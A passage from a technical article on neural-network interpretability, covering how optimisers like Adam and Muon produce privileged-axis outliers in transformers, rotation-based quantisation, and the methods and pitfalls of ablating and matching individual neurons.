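One learned scale $\alpha$ applies to every coordinate, so the operation works the same way however the axes are rotated. The model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. LayerNorm's axis dependence therefore wasn't causing the outliers.

Another possible explanation was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose accuracy when they add a very large number to a very small one, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model with the modified normalisation, multiplying every matrix that reads from the residual stream by a random rotation and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse. If the model needed its original axes for numerical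 reasons, its predictions should have become worse. The rotations increased the loss slightly on average, but the changes were tiny compared with the model's loss of about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error) and much smaller than the differences between training runs with different seeds.

Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in.

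- In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and the inverse when it writes to it. All the layers compute in one set of axes, and the stream carries information between them in another.
- In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own random rotation, so the layers don't share a set of axes.

Both models ended up with essentially the same loss as the ordinary one. The loss curves differed slightly at first, but within about a billion tokens the differences were no larger than noise. In both models, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

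The shared-rotation model still had outliers, though. Elhage and colleagues looked at its activations after the rotation, just before they entered the MLP, and found tails about as heavy as in the ordinary model. So the outliers appeared along the axes in which the layers compute. In the independent-rotations model, the tails were small even there. This suggests that a single layer has only a weak effect, and that large outliers develop when many layers share the same axes.

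The two models trained equally well, but this is limited evidence because each rotation sits next to a trainable matrix that can learn to undo it. If one placed a fixed rotation between the weights of an image classifier's layer and its ReLU and trained the whole network from scratch, the weights could likewise absorb the rotation, and the network could represent exactly the same functions as before. Brown and colleagues prevented this by freezing the layer.

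The two experiments that rotate a trained network make a better comparison. The transformer's loss barely changed without any retraining, while the image classifier's error rose a lot even though its later layers could adapt.

### How Adam can single out axes

By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the optimiser they had used. An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. (The gradient says how the loss changes as each weight changes.) The simplest kind, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, moves all the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. Adam instead updates each weight $w_i$ by

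$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A weight with small gradients therefore takes almost as large a step as one with big gradients.

Training with Adam depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two weights have a steady gradient of (1, 0.1), SGD moves mostly along the first axis. Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves equally far along both axes, in the direction (1, 1) if we ignore the minus sign. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.78, −0.64) in the new coordinates, and Adam moves in the direction (1, −1). In the original coordinates, this is a step along the first axis only. SGD would take the same step in both cases.

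Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that SGD always behaves this way. Let $f$ be the loss and $R$ a rotation of the space of weights. The rotated loss, $f^{(R)}(w) = f(R^\top w)$, has gradient $R\,\nabla f(w)$ at the rotated point $Rw$. One step of SGD from there gives

$$Rw - \eta R\,\nabla f(w) = R\,\big(w - \eta\,\nabla f(w)\big),$$

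which is the rotated version of the ordinary step.

Suppose that normalisation in the residual stream treats all axes alike and that the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction. Any starting point is then exactly as likely as a rotated copy of it. SGD, unlike Adam, turns rotated starting points into rotated trained networks. So with SGD, a strong feature in the residual stream is no more likely to end up along a coordinate axis than along any other direction.

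*S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, summarises a 2024 comparison in which the same model was trained with Adam and with SGD. With Adam, the *excess kurtosis* (the kurtosis minus 3) grew to over 100, while with SGD it remained close to zero throughout training. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that the optimiser matters, but the model was trained on simple children's stories and had only 12 million parameters, far fewer than the models in which outliers cause trouble.

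Adam also seems to benefit from the native axes of the weights. Maes and colleagues left each network unchanged but rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotated the resulting updates back. When the rotation mixed all of a network's weights together, training slowed by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model and by 96% for a small vision transformer. A ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, was hardly affected.

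These results are roughly compatible with those from the rotated transformers, which trained as well as the ordinary one, because rotating the residual stream is a much milder change than mixing all the weights of a network. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the rotation mixes only weights that lead to the same output neuron, and Maes and colleagues found that this kind of rotation did no significant harm. For a matrix that writes to the stream, it mixes weights that come from the same input neuron. This slowed training in their experiments, though less than broader rotations did.

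Adam's dependence on axes can also change what a model learns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that rotating the data can strongly affect how well an Adam-trained model generalises in a classification problem whose best boundary is curved.

The form of Adam's update shows how it can treat the axes differently from other directions, but doesn't explain why large values concentrate on a few coordinates.

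### What else produces outliers

He, Noci and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's squared activation over many inputs. It equals 1 if all coordinates are equally large on average, and the number of coordinates if a single one dominates.

They confirmed that changing the type of normalisation doesn't prevent outliers. With every version they tried, the peak kurtosis during training was more than 10,000 times its initial value, and a version without learned scales had the highest peak. But when they removed the usual normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, the outliers became much smaller. In models with 7 billion parameters, the average kurtosis exceeded 600 with normalisation and stayed below 10 without it, at about the same loss. Both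 models used Adam.

So normalisation can encourage outliers even if it has no preference among the axes. He and colleagues link this to how similar a layer's representations of different inputs are. Let $X$ be a table of activations with $n$ inputs as rows and $d$ coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d \cdot \text{kurtosis} \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^\top\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

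The right side compares every input with every other, so it is large if the layer represents all inputs in nearly the same way. Then the kurtosis or the second term on the left must also be large. The second term measures how strongly different coordinates vary together.

A rotation can move some of the total from one term on the left to the other, but it can't change the right side. Suppose a layer gives almost the same vector for every input. If that vector is $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, the kurtosis is 1. If it has the same length but lies along one axis, the kurtosis is $d$. The vectors for different inputs are equally similar in both cases. This suggests that the architecture makes these vectors similar, and the optimiser helps determine whether the component they share falls on a few axes. In the experiments, the layers with the most extreme outliers were also the ones whose vectors were most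 similar across inputs. He and colleagues note that this link depends on whether the optimiser rescales each weight separately.

They also found that lowering Adam's learning rate or raising its $\epsilon$ reduced the outliers. If $\epsilon$ is much bigger than $\sqrt{v_i}$, the denominator of Adam's update is nearly the same for every weight, so Adam behaves more like SGD. In the 7-billion-parameter model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ brought the peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning considerably.

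A better option was SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated set of weight axes, which are computed from the gradients and updated during training. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard normalisation, switching from Adam to SOAP cut the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.40 to 14.80, so the outliers weren't necessary for predicting text well.

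### Training large models without outliers

Muon is a newer optimiser that also avoids rescaling individual weights. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a single object, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. The update keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal:

$$U\Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; UV^\top.$$

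If we rotate the gradient by $R$, the update becomes $RUV^\top$, which is the old update rotated by $R$. So Muon, unlike Adam, treats all axes on either side of the matrix the same.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prevents outliers in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They combined Muon with a normalisation layer that has one learned scale for all coordinates, and with two extra trainable matrices, one between the word embeddings and the residual stream and one before the output. They still trained the embeddings with Adam, which is faster and seems to work better. The extra matrices keep the axes that Adam favours in the embeddings from being the axes of the stream. After training, one can merge these matrices into the embeddings.

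After 100 billion tokens of training, the excess kurtosis was as follows:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon with both other changes, and Adam for the embeddings | 0.04 |

Muon alone hardly helped. Adding one of the other two changes reduced the figure to 66.69 or 703.23, depending on which was added, and the figure stayed near zero throughout training only when all three were used.

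These numbers complicate the claim that Adam causes the outliers. Elhage and colleagues found outliers in a model with Adam and an axis-neutral normalisation, and Park and colleagues found them in models that used Muon for all or nearly all matrices. It seems that more than one part of the training setup can privilege the axes, so removing one source isn't enough if another remains. Park and colleagues suggest that once outliers form anywhere in the network, they spread through the rest of it. It is unclear why the small SGD model needed no such precautions, but its size may be the reason.

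The model trained with the full combination performed almost as well as the one trained with Adam. It averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model, and its perplexity was slightly better. A longer run on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers. *Attention sinks*, a pattern in which attention heads concentrate on the first token or a few others, still appeared without outliers, though some researchers had thought that sinks and outliers occurred together.

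Muon has spread quickly. *MuonIO* (2026) lists Moonlight and Kimi K2 among the large models trained with it, but notes that standard versions still leave out the embeddings and the output layer. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) says that developers usually train such parameters with Adam. A model trained with Muon may therefore still have privileged residual coordinates.

Switching optimisers late may not make much difference either. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were practically tied. The choice of optimiser may matter little at this stage because the original training has already established the axes.

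Outliers are avoidable, but a coordinate that is large because of Adam may still carry information that the model uses. *S2D* treats the main directions in a model's weights as meaningful and attributes their extreme magnitudes mostly to the optimiser.

### Rotating finished models to compress them

Engineers care about outliers because of *quantisation*, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If most coordinates lie between −3 and 3 but one is 20, 16 evenly spaced values from −20 to 20 are about 2.7 apart, which is too coarse to keep much information about the ordinary coordinates. If a rotation first spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, the vector may fit between −4 and 4, where the spacing is about 0.5.

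Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) turned this into a practical method, *QuaRot*, which rotates the residual stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix. Computers can apply this kind of rotation quickly, and it mixes all the coordinates in equal proportions. In two dimensions, for instance, a Hadamard matrix turns (20, 0) into (14.1, 14.1).

The procedure is close to the one Elhage and colleagues used to test for rounding effects, except that it first moves the learned scales of the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights. The rotation becomes part of the weights, so it adds no computation. Before quantisation, the rotated model's output matches the original's, apart from tiny numerical errors. With the full method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks when all its weights and activations used four bits.

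Park and colleagues show how much difference this can make. When they rounded their Adam-trained model to four bits in the simplest way, its perplexity was about 14,476, too high for the model to be useful. GPTQ, which rounds weights more carefully but doesn't rotate them, reduced the perplexity to 3,723, and QuaRot reduced it to 16.6.

Some rotations are better for this purpose than others, even though all of them preserve the function. According to *DFRot* (2024), random Hadamard rotations give better results than random rotations in general. *SpinQuant* (2024), inspired partly by Elhage and colleagues, learns the rotation. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the accuracy lost to one form of quantisation from 12.1 points to 1.6.

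The method works differently inside the feed-forward blocks. Ashkboos and colleagues can merge the inverse rotation into the matrix that follows the MLP neurons, but they can't merge the rotation itself into the matrices before them, because the nonlinearity is in between. The model therefore has to compute the rotation for every token, after the nonlinearity has acted on the neurons along their native axes.

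## Removing single units and measuring the damage

Ablation changes only one unit in a layer, whereas rotation changes all of them at once. Researchers run a trained network on test inputs, replace one unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, and measure how much the loss rises or the accuracy falls. They usually don't retrain the network afterward.

### What to put in place of the activation

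Suppose a unit has activation $a$ on the current input, and that its activations over many inputs have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. There are three common replacements:

- *zero ablation* sets the activation to 0;
- *mean ablation* sets it to $\mu$;
- *resampled ablation* sets it to $a'$, the unit's activation on some other input, picked at random.

The next layer receives the change in activation multiplied by the unit's outgoing weights. The average squared changes are

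$$\mathbb{E}[(0-a)^2] = \mu^2+\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(\mu-a)^2] = \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(a'-a)^2] = 2\sigma^2.$$

Suppose a unit's activation has mean 5 and variance 1. The expected squared change in the activation is 26 if it is replaced with zero, 1 if it is replaced with its mean, and 2 if it is replaced with its value on another random input. Nearly all of the change from zeroing comes from removing the constant 5, which carries no information about the input. Zero ablation can therefore make a unit look important when its activation hardly varies.

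Mean ablation changes a unit's activation less than replacing it with any other fixed value would, but the unit may never take its mean value. If a unit is at 10 for 1% of images and at 0 for the rest, its mean is 0.1. Resampling always inserts a realistic value, but that value may not fit with the other units' activations, and the results have to be averaged over several random draws.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared zero and mean ablation as they removed more and more units from image classifiers. Mean ablation did significantly more damage, even though it is the smaller change. One possible reason is that ReLU units often output zero, so later layers received many zeros in training but hardly ever received input from many units fixed at their averages.

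### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks generalise to new inputs while others only memorise their training data. They shuffled some of the labels in standard image datasets, so that networks could fit those images only by memorising them. After training, they zeroed units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals.

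The same pattern appeared in 200 networks that were trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and differed only in seed and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood more removals than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks, the area under the curve of accuracy against units removed had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

A network that depends heavily on single units therefore tends to generalise badly. But this doesn't show that the neuron axes are special, because the memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the units at once, which pushes the activation vector in random directions.

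Morcos and colleagues also asked whether a unit matters more if it responds mainly to one class. They measured this with a *class selectivity* index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

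A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods focusing on highly selective units may be misleading.

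Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, then zeroed individual units. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

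Overall accuracy barely reflects these losses because it is averaged over so many classes. If accuracy on one class out of 365 falls by 50 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues replicated the earlier result that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. They then removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

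A unit's tuning also helps predict which class will suffer most when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from five seeds and fitted a simple predictor to the units of three of these networks. For units in the other two, the predictor identified the worst-hit class about 39% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. So the link between tuning and damage carries over to new training runs, though this doesn't show that the same units recur across runs, or that removing recurring units does more damage than removing others.

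In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a version of this experiment on VGG-16, a larger convolutional network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They studied the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone damaged the network's performance on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images.

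The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how removing units affected the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places (chance is 50%) and its accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%).

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
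| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results for other classes were similar. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced the network's accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues also removed the 20 units most closely associated with trees. The area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 "door" units to high values added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

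These experiments show that small groups of units can have specific effects, but they only compare units with other units. A search through 512 rotated directions might also find 20 whose removal ruins the network's ability to recognize ski resorts.

### Training networks to be less selective

A network may depend on selective units only because it happened to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation can't show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself, using the loss

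$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{selectivity}},$$

where the last term is the average selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards them. They trained 20 networks from different seeds for each setting.

In ResNet18, a residual network that classified small images into 200 classes, an $\alpha$ of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With an $\alpha$ of −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. A smaller residual network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose nearly all of its selectivity while its accuracy dropped by about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, and at an $\alpha$ of 5, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%.

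The penalty may have merely rotated the selectivity away from the neuron axes, into directions where the index couldn't detect it. In one of two checks for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks with a similarity measure that ignores rotations and other invertible linear maps. If the penalty had only caused a rotation, a penalised network should be as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one, but it was less similar to the ordinary network.

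They then searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, but hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Highly selective directions therefore remained near the output, so the network may have moved some selectivity there from single neurons to combinations of them.

The results count against the idea that good image classifiers need units tuned to single classes. They are weaker evidence about features that several classes share. A unit that responds equally to five of ten classes and never to the other five separates the two groups perfectly, but its selectivity is only about 0.38. Selective units may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they are important for learning in the first few epochs (passes through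 the training data).

### Effects that simple measures miss

In language models, too, the choice of measurement can hide what a neuron does. Katz and Belinkov, and later Gurnee and colleagues, found MLP neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had very large outgoing weights, which weight decay penalizes, yet seemed to have little effect on which word the model predicted. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these *entropy neurons* work.

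At the end of a transformer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores. Entropy neurons add to the stream almost entirely along these directions. This makes the stream's vector longer, and since normalisation divides by the vector's size, all the scores shrink.

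Suppose the part of the stream that affects the scores has length 10. If an entropy neuron adds 7.5 at a right angle to it, the total length becomes $\sqrt{10^2+7.5^2} = 12.5$, and normalisation shrinks every score by an extra 20%. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2, the difference falls to 1.6. The model still favours the same token, but that token's probability falls from 88% to 83%.

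Stolfo and colleagues tested this with mean ablation. Let $x$ be the final residual vector, $n_i$ the neuron's activation, $\bar n_i$ its mean and $w_i$ its outgoing weights. Ablation changes the vector to

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i.$$

Stolfo and colleagues measured the average absolute change in loss twice. For the *total effect*, they normalised the new vector in the usual way. For the *direct effect*, they divided by the same number as before the ablation, so that the neuron couldn't act through the normalisation. The two effects didn't differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. They also found neurons of this kind in several other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

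A researcher who looked only at the direct effect, or only at how often the top prediction changed, would therefore dismiss these neurons.

Some neurons do nothing, at least on the inputs that researchers have tried. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. All of these "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network. Replacing a dead neuron's activation with zero, its mean or a resampled value changes nothing, because all three values are zero.

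Voita and colleagues note that a dead neuron might respond to a pattern too rare to appear in their text. Many live neurons in the early layers are highly specialised. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that respond to just a few tokens, mostly variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Suppose such a word makes up one token in 10,000, and removing its neuron raises the loss on that word by 1 nat. The average loss then rises by only 0.0001 nats. An average over all text therefore hides the neuron, just as overall accuracy hid the waterfall unit.

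### Small sets of units that break a model

Other ablations have very large effects. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest sets of units whose removal stops a language model from working. They added random noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units in that order, adding one at a time to the zeroed set, until the perplexity was at least ten times its original value.

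They tried this on 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Here are some of the results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | $6.25 \times 10^{21}$ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |

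Qin and colleagues removed critical units from a 70-billion-parameter model and asked it for the capital of France. The probability it gave "Paris" was 74% with one unit removed and 46% with two, then collapsed to 0.0005% with three.

These units may not be MLP neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, while the feed-forward blocks of a model that size contain only a few million hidden units. Most of the critical units belong to "down_proj", the matrix that writes a block's result into the residual stream. If they are outputs of this matrix, they correspond to residual coordinates, and the finding may be closely related to the outliers that Adam and normalisation encourage. Qin and colleagues say they ruled out outliers of scale as the explanation, but their ranking favours units whose activations change by large amounts.

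The number of critical units also varies a lot between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) progressively masked down_proj in two models that process images and text. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed at step 5, but InstructBLIP, whose language model is of similar size, did not collapse until about step 1,200.

Similar claims about single weights have been confirmed in some models but not others. Yu and colleagues reported that some models contain "super weights", individual weights whose removal badly damages the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed this for the OLMo models. But zeroing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though the Qwen model's were larger than OLMo-1B's. The paper concludes that a weight's size isn't enough to identify it as critical.

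### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation can also make an important unit look useless. Suppose three identical units each add 1 to the score for "waterfall", and the network gives the right answer whenever the score is above 0.5. Removing any one of them leaves a score of 2 and does no damage. Someone who tested the units one by one would conclude that none of them mattered, even though removing all three makes the network fail.

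There is some evidence that redundancy of this kind has misled researchers. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Amjad, Liu and Geiger found, like Morcos and colleagues, that removing selective units individually did little damage. But when Amjad and colleagues removed many units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be beneficial. The language models in Qin's experiment also collapsed only when several units were removed together.

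*Dropout* encourages redundancy by randomly switching off some of the units at each training step, so a network does better if it doesn't depend on any single one. Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing single units from the trained network did much less damage to accuracy on individual classes than in the original, and fewer units had a recognisable meaning. The network was 2% less accurate overall. Morcos and colleagues found that dropout protected networks until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly. This would happen if they contained just enough redundant copies to withstand the dropout used in training.

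In *self-repair*, other parts of the network change what they do in response to the ablation. Imagine a unit that passes on a signal $s$, so that its activation is $a = s$, and a later unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(s-a)$. The output is their sum,

$$a + \text{ReLU}(s-a).$$

For positive $s$, the later unit is inactive as long as the first one works. If we set $a$ to zero, the later unit becomes active and supplies $s$ instead. The ablation therefore doesn't change the output, even though the first unit carried the entire signal in the intact network.

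Normalisation can cause a weaker form of self-repair. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the residual stream in the direction of the correct answer, and the rest of the stream has length 8 and is perpendicular to that direction. The total length is 10, so normalisation divides the support for the correct answer by 10, giving 0.6. If we remove one of the neurons, the length falls to about 8.54 and the support to $3/8.54 = 0.35$. If the length had stayed at 10, the support would have fallen to 0.30, so normalisation offsets about a sixth of the loss.

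A unit's direct effect is the effect of removing it while the later parts of the network are held at their original values. Measuring it would reveal what the first unit contributed in the backup example, but it misses what entropy neurons contribute. It is therefore safer to report both the direct effect and the total effect, which is measured with the later parts free to respond.

### Comparing a neuron with other directions

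In the linear network from earlier, removing a unit did damage even though no axis was special. Removing any direction along which activations vary a lot can also do damage.

Take two units with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. Along the diagonal direction, the activation is $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2(0.8)}{2} = 1.8.$$

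The variance along the other diagonal is 0.2. The variances along the two diagonals add up to 2, the same total as for the neurons, because a rotation doesn't change the total variance. Removing a neuron erases half of this total, while removing the first diagonal erases 90% of it.

How much damage this does depends on what the next layer computes. The average squared error for three simple outputs is:

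| Output | Remove unit 1 | Remove the first diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1 + a_2$ | 1 | 3.6 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| $a_1 - a_2$ | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter who removed only unit 1 would see the same damage in all three cases. But in the first case, a direction that isn't a neuron matters much more than unit 1. In the second, unit 1 is the important direction, and removing it does slightly more damage than removing a diagonal direction with nearly twice the variance.

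A proper control therefore removes random directions with the same variance as the neuron:

1. Record the layer's activations on many inputs and compute their mean $\bar a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The variance along a direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^\top \Sigma u$.
2. For each neuron, find random directions whose variance is close to the neuron's own. In the two-unit example, no direction other than the neurons themselves has a variance of exactly 1, but a layer with hundreds of units offers plenty of choice.
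3. Replace the activation vector $a$ with $a - \big(u^\top(a-\bar a)\big)u$. If $u$ is a neuron axis, this is ordinary mean ablation.
4. Compare the damage using the same measure for both. If the experiment picks out the 20 most harmful neurons from 512, it should also pick out the 20 most harmful directions from 512.

Zhou and colleagues compared removing single neurons with removing random directions. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a neuron did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. It also did more damage to overall accuracy, but the difference was tiny.

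They describe no matching for variance between neurons and random directions, which limits what the comparison can show. A random direction mixes all the units, so its variance is on average the mean of theirs. If 70 units out of 100 are dead and the other 30 each have a variance of 1, a typical random direction has a variance of about 0.3. Removing a live neuron would then do more damage than removing a random direction simply because the neuron's activity varies more.

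Still, such a difference would be evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary, even without matching for variance. If the native axes were just another random rotation, they wouldn't contain 70 silent units, and removing neurons would do about as much damage as removing random directions. Matching for variance tests the stronger claim that neurons matter for more than the amount of activity they carry. It would be especially useful for residual coordinates, because the training method can make a few of them very large.

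Zhou and colleagues found that removing neurons did more damage than removing random directions, and their method of removal probably didn't bias the comparison toward that result. Zeroing a ReLU unit leaves the other activations unchanged, but removing a rotated direction can produce negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. For example, removing the diagonal direction from (3, 0) leaves (1.5, −1.5). The next layer received no negative activations in training, so these values may add to the damage from removing random directions.

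## Matching neurons between training runs

Ablation measures what a unit does in one trained network, but not whether the same unit would appear again if someone trained the network from another seed. To test that, researchers first have to decide which neuron in the second network, if any, corresponds to a given neuron in the first. They can't match neurons by their position in the layer, because the numbering is arbitrary. Incoming weights aren't much help either, since their order depends on the numbering of neurons in the previous layer, so researchers compare the neurons' activity instead.

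### How to pair neurons

Run both networks on the same inputs and record every neuron's activations. If $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in network A and $y_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in network B, their correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\bar{x}_i)(y_j-\bar{y}_j)\big]}{\sigma_{x_i}\,\sigma_{y_j}},$$

where the bars mark averages over the inputs and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change it, which is convenient because one can rescale ReLU neurons without changing what the network computes.

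Suppose each network has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A1 and A2 both resemble B2, and the common ways of pairing neurons deal with this differently:

- *Best match* gives each neuron in A whichever neuron in B it correlates with most. A1 and A2 both get B2, A3 gets B3, and the average correlation is 0.8.
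- *One-to-one matching* uses every neuron exactly once and makes the total correlation as high as possible. The best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.63. A2 ends up with a partner that barely resembles it.
- *Mutual nearest neighbours* are pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. A1 and B2 form one such pair, and A3 and B3 form another. A2 has no partner, because B2 correlates more strongly with A1.

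The *permutation-correlation* of a layer with $n$ neurons is the average correlation under one-to-one matching:

$$\text{permutation-correlation} = \max_{p}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{i,\,p(i)},$$

where $p$ runs over all the ways of assigning B's neurons to A's. Brown and colleagues write it as a sum of covariances, which comes to the same thing if every neuron's activations have a variance of 1 and one divides by $n$. They then average over the layers of the network. A value of 1 means that the two layers contain the same neurons in a different order, apart from scale and constant shifts.

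A low value is harder to define. If a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance and B is A rotated by 45 degrees, the permutation-correlation is still 0.71. With 512 such neurons and a random rotation, a typical best match is only about 0.13. Correlations between real neurons raise these figures by an amount that depends on the network. A permutation-correlation of 0.4, for example, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the value for two unrelated sets of axes.

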